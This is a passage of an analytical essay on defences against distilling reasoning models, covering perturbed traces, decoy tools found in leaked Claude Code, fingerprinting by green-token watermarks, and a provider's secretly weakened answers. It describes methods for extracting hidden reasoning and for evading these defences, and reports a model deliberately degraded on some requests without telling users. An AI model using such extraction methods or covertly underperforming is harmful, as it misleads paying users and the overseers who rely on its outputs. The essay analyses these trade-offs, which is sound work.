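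Under antidistillation sampling, 9 of the 40 correct answers had reasoning that failed the test, compared with 6 of 42 under CALA. The difference between the defences could easily be chance, and we don't know how many of these faults the defences caused because there was no undefended teacher for comparison. Still, a careful reader of such traces would fairly often find a mistake or a gap in the reasoning behind a correct answer, and might reject the answer because of it.

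Defences that work during generation at least show the reader the text from which the teacher produced its answer. A defence that edits the finished trace does not. If the teacher made a mistake and the rewriter smoothed it over, the reader would be approving reasoning that the teacher never wrote. (An unaltered trace is no guarantee either, since what a model writes may not match how it reached the answer.)

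Defences can also change the tone of a model's reasoning. Allouah found that the product of experts usually kept the whole argument but removed the hesitation and backtracking, and sometimes took a shorter route. In one problem, $f(xy) = f(x)/y$ and $f(30) = 20$, and the task is to find $f(40)$. The undefended teacher first worked out a general formula for $f$, while the product of experts put $x = 30$ and $y = 4/3$ into the equation and got 15. Most readers would prefer the second solution, but hesitation can help a reader see where the teacher was unsure and which step to check. DOGe does the opposite, adding doubts and needless checks to reasoning that may be sound.

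Defenders reply that a readable altered trace may be better than no trace. That seems right for the product of experts and for CALA at low strength, because a person can mostly follow and check their traces. The argument doesn't hold when the trace is only a few words long or is a page of the word "raid" repeated.

The reply also assumes that readers know what kind of text they are getting. Users know that a summary leaves out details, but they may take an altered trace for the model's full, unaltered working. The provider could tell users that it alters traces, but that would warn copiers to clean the text before training on it.

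## Do providers use such defences, and should they?

No major provider seems to have publicly described an output-perturbation defence running on its service. The public evidence consists of a brief claim by Google, a plan announced by Anthropic and some leaked Anthropic code.

### What companies have said

Google has come closest to confirming that it uses such a defence. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) listed "real-time proactive defenses that can degrade student model performance" among Google's protections, without saying how they work. The phrase could refer to altered text, or just to Google's usual practice of summarising its Gemini models' reasoning before showing it to users, since student models learn less from a summary. In one campaign, someone sent more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently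 to copy it in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning.

In a February post, Anthropic said it was developing safeguards that would make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". By October it had results to report, but the defences it described restrict access to Claude's reasoning instead of distorting it.

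许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes three layers of defence at Anthropic. New API accounts can't edit the history of a conversation, which closes off one way of extracting hidden reasoning. A classifier blocks suspicious requests, such as those to translate Claude's earlier reasoning into another language. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests. Anthropic puts the classifier's false-alarm rate below 0.1%, so a few honest customers will be charged for requests that were wrongly blocked, though they will know it has happened.

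Anthropic said early evidence showed that distillers were collecting about 90% to 99% less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the same result as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The figure presumably covers only extraction that Anthropic can detect.

OpenAI also withholds its models' reasoning. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who, from early July 2026, manipulated the models into reproducing that reasoning without breaking any encryption or getting into a database.

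### Decoy tools in leaked code

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. The programmer alex000kim (2026) found a setting called ANTI_DISTILLATION_CC. When it is on, Claude Code sends a request to Anthropic's server to add "fake tools" to the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. A coding agent's system prompt normally lists the tools it can use, such as one for reading files, so a fake tool would be a description of a tool that doesn't exist. If the model tried to use it, anyone recording the session to train an imitator would record that mistake too.

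Trend Micro, a security company, also reported the fake tools. The leaked code runs on the user's computer, but the server adds the fakes, so the leak shows that Anthropic built a way to request them but doesn't show how many sessions received them or whether they harmed any student model. *Inside Claude Code* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who blamed the leak on human error in packaging the release. The quoted statement doesn't mention the fake tools.

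A second mechanism substituted a summary for the text that the agent writes between tool calls. The server could later restore the original, but someone recording the traffic would get only the summary. The leaked code enabled this only for Anthropic's own staff.

According to alex000kim, a serious copier could find ways around both mechanisms in about an hour. The program requested fake tools only in sessions that used the official command-line program and connected directly to Anthropic. A copier could reach the model another way, or delete the request before it got to the server.

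Libon and colleagues cite the leak and OpenAI's reasoning summaries as evidence that several major providers already use output perturbation, but this applies the term too broadly. A summary mainly leaves information out, and fake tools change the model's input, with an uncertain effect on its output. There is no public evidence that any provider uses antidistillation sampling, DOGe or the other methods in the earlier sections.

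### Secretly weakened answers in Claude Fable 5

The best evidence of how customers react to secretly altered answers comes from a safeguard with a different purpose. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it stated in the system card (a document about the model's testing and safeguards) that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests about developing leading language models and would not tell users.

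WinBuzzer (2026) described the hidden limits as an anti-distillation safeguard, but the system card doesn't support that. Willison, in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, quotes a passage that contrasts them with Anthropic's visible measures against distillation. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes the launch post, which says that Anthropic sends suspected distillation requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and informs users.

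Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). They still caused a backlash, and within days Anthropic apologised and said it would visibly switch the affected requests to Opus 4.8. A provider that secretly perturbed its outputs could expect a similar reaction if customers found out, even if it altered very few responses.

### Money and missing safeguards

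A company might want such a defence because copying could cost it money. That is a weaker reason for anyone else to want one, since customers also benefit from cheap competitors. The best argument that others should want one too is that companies may invest less in new models if competitors can copy them immediately.

Kolter, who developed antidistillation sampling with Savani and colleagues, made a broader safety argument in his 2025 talk. He argued that closed models should stay ahead of open ones for at least a while, so that people have time to understand what the new models can do. Others share Anthropic's worry that copies lose their safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns of cyberattacks in *Adversarial Distillation*, and OpenAI warned of misuse in biology and chemistry in a memo to Congress (Taipei Times, 2026).

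These warnings also come from interested parties, and the weight they deserve depends on how much distillation adds to the danger. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to establish how much it adds before they restrict models. If a rival could reach the same ability a few months later without distillation, a successful defence would delay the danger by only those months.

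Kolter's argument requires only that a defence delay imitators, so an imperfect one could still help. But a defence that lowers an adaptive student's benchmark score by a few points probably won't delay imitators long enough to be useful. Such defences are also hard to target. Providers already try to refuse plainly dangerous requests, so the remaining worry is that a student will learn general skills such as coding from answers to harmless ones. To prevent that, a provider would have to alter its answers to ordinary coding questions, which many customers pay for.

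### Would providers show more reasoning?

Savani and colleagues' most distinctive argument is that their method would give providers less reason to hide their models' reasoning. In slides for *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026), Xu, Robey and colleagues say users should care because people now let models solve problems and even make decisions for them, and hidden reasoning makes this less transparent.

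Users would benefit from seeing more of the reasoning, but a provider would show it only if the altered traces protected its model about as well as its current summaries do. In Anthropic's tests, a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Summaries lowered the student's score by nearly nine points without changing Claude's answer. A perturbation that did the same while leaving the trace complete and readable would be better for everyone except the copier, but so far the readable ones have either lost much of their effect against adaptive students or not been tested against them.

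Supporters can reply that hiding reasoning isn't reliable either. Besides the campaigns against Google and OpenAI, Anthropic says Moonshot AI tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum describes less direct methods, such as asking a model to criticise someone else's reasoning and inferring from the criticism how the model would have approached the problem. A provider could perturb the reasoning it hides, so that any that leaked would be poor training material. This would protect the provider, but users would see no more of the reasoning than they do now.

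The openness argument is still a prediction. No provider seems to have promised to publish its models' full reasoning if a good enough defence became available. Companies also have a reason besides competition to hide raw reasoning, since it can contain material they wouldn't want in a finished answer.

### Paying for altered answers

People object to secrecy partly because they consider it unfair. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov described the hidden limits as "Premium rates for degraded output." Critics quoted by Fortune said a tool should either do what someone asks or tell them it won't. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* defended Anthropic's right to use visible filters, even frustrating ones, but called the hidden limits the damaging part of the story.

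Anthropic argued that enforcing its terms through the model avoided helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Keeping a defence secret also has a practical advantage because, as WinBuzzer noted, visible safeguards are easier to probe. A copier who sees a warning can change the request until the warning disappears.

Secrecy helps less with output perturbation, because a copier can detect the changes without being warned. The countermeasures in Libon and colleagues' tests used only the text. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies they accuse already run quality checks designed to detect defensive measures. Secrecy may therefore hide the defence better from ordinary customers, who have no reason to run such checks, than from the copiers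 it is meant for.

A provider could compromise by disclosing that it alters some outputs while keeping the details secret. Customers could then decide whether to accept the risk, and researchers would know to ask for unaltered access before publishing a benchmark result. This would answer much of the objection, though customers still couldn't tell whether a particular answer had been altered.

### Research and competition

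Much distillation is ordinary research. *Distilling the arguments down*, for instance, recounts how a Stanford group fine-tuned a small Qwen model on reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model. If Google had perturbed those traces, the group might have concluded that its training method didn't work. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* warns that phrases such as "distillation attacks" could make a common research technique sound like a crime.

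Providers have difficulty telling harmful uses from harmless ones. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that every extraction method it lists also has harmless uses. It would help if providers stated publicly which uses they allow and offered authorised routes, such as the distillation services that Google already sells. But a provider that grants exemptions is also choosing who may compete with it. Anthropic's terms already prohibit using Claude to build competing models, and a hidden defence would let the company enforce that rule without having to justify its decision to the customer or a court.

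### Relying on protection that fails

Libon and colleagues worry that companies and regulators will trust a defence because it passed a weak test. A regulator might accept it as proof that a provider has protected a dangerous ability from being copied, or a company might release a model that it would otherwise have restricted. They argue that a defence that looks more effective than it is could do more harm than no defence, because it draws attention and money away from better protection.

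Supporters can fairly reply that security rarely depends on one measure, and that a weak defence still adds to a copier's costs. The objection is to exaggerated claims, and a provider could answer it by publishing results against copiers who clean the text, query the model again and train further. But a secret defence can't get this public scrutiny. For example, a regulator has no way to assess Google's statement that its defences "can" degrade student models.

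### Proving the copying afterwards

A provider can also let the student learn and try to prove later where it learned. Xu and colleagues, including several developers of antidistillation sampling, adapted that method to do this and called the result antidistillation fingerprinting.

It builds on an older watermark that uses a secret key and the last few tokens to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each step. In these experiments, half the tokens were green. The older method adds the same amount to every green token's logit, so the teacher chooses green tokens more often than chance. A student trained on the teacher's text then picks up a little of this preference.

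Xu and colleagues instead favour the green tokens that will teach a student that preference most effectively. Let $q_t$ be the proxy student's probability for token $t$, and $S$ the set of green tokens. The score added to the teacher's log-probability, after multiplying by a strength $\lambda$, is

$$\Delta_t = q_t\,\bigl(\mathbb{1}[t\in S]-L\bigr),\qquad L=\sum_{i\in S}q_i$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[t\in S]$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and $L$ is the proxy's total probability of choosing green. The formula comes from the same inner product as antidistillation sampling, with $L$ in place of the loss on held-out problems. But the green list changes at every token, which changes $L$ and its gradient. To avoid recomputing the gradient each time, Xu and colleagues assume that training on one token's logit has about the same effect as training on any other's, and that the effects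 don't overlap. The score then needs only one forward pass through the proxy.

Suppose that "Alright" is the only green token among the three possible first words of the solution about Betty's wallet. With $\lambda = 4$ and a temperature of 1:

| Token | Proxy's probability | Score | Teacher's probability, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (red) | 0.50 | −0.125 | 0.60 → 0.34 |
| Alright (green) | 0.25 | +0.188 | 0.30 → 0.59 |
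| Betty (red) | 0.25 | −0.063 | 0.10 → 0.07 |

A nonsense word on the green list would get a score close to zero, whereas the older watermark would boost that word as much as it boosts "Alright". The scores are also tiny where the proxy is nearly certain of the next token. If it gives "5" a probability of 0.98 after "100 − 95 =", no token's score can exceed 0.02 in size.

To test a suspected copy, the owner gives it $n$ passages and measures $g$, the average probability that its next token is green. For a model that has never encountered the fingerprint, $g$ should be close to 0.5. The chance of such a model scoring at least as high as an observed $g$ above 0.5 is at most

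$$p = e^{-2n(g-0.5)^2}$$

If $g$ is 0.52, $p$ is 0.45 with 1,000 passages, which is no evidence, but 0.0003 with 10,000. The owner doesn't need the suspect model's weights, because they can sample its next tokens and count the green ones, though this needs more queries to get equally strong evidence.

In one comparison on GSM8K with equally accurate teachers, the new method lowered $p$ from 0.09 to 0.01. That is a clear improvement, but it is weak grounds for a public accusation, because an owner who tested 100 innocent models against that threshold could wrongly accuse one of them. Stronger fingerprints reduce the teacher's accuracy further. When Xu and colleagues mixed marked and unmarked training data, they used a fingerprint strong enough to reduce the teacher's accuracy to 52%, and the signal weakened as the marked share fell. They expect providers to mark only responses to suspicious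 requests, so honest users would run the same risk of being wrongly suspected as under a perturbation defence.

Unlike perturbation, fingerprinting is meant to leave the student's abilities intact. When the proxy and the student were the same model, even a strong fingerprint barely affected the student's accuracy. A copier can test the student to see whether cleaning has defeated a perturbation, but needs the secret key to check whether it has removed a fingerprint. A provider could therefore announce that it marks its outputs and still keep the mark hard to find. However, paraphrasing would replace many of the chosen tokens and might remove the signal without the copier detecting it.

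A positive test also indicates only that a model trained on marked text, not who collected the text or whether they knew where it came from. A developer could pick up marked answers that other people had posted online. The test also comes after the student has learned, so it can limit the spread of dangerous abilities only by deterring copiers. Sokhansanj considers patent and trade-secret claims a poor fit for distillation, which leaves a provider relying mainly on its terms of service. These would be hard to enforce against a foreign company that used false accounts.
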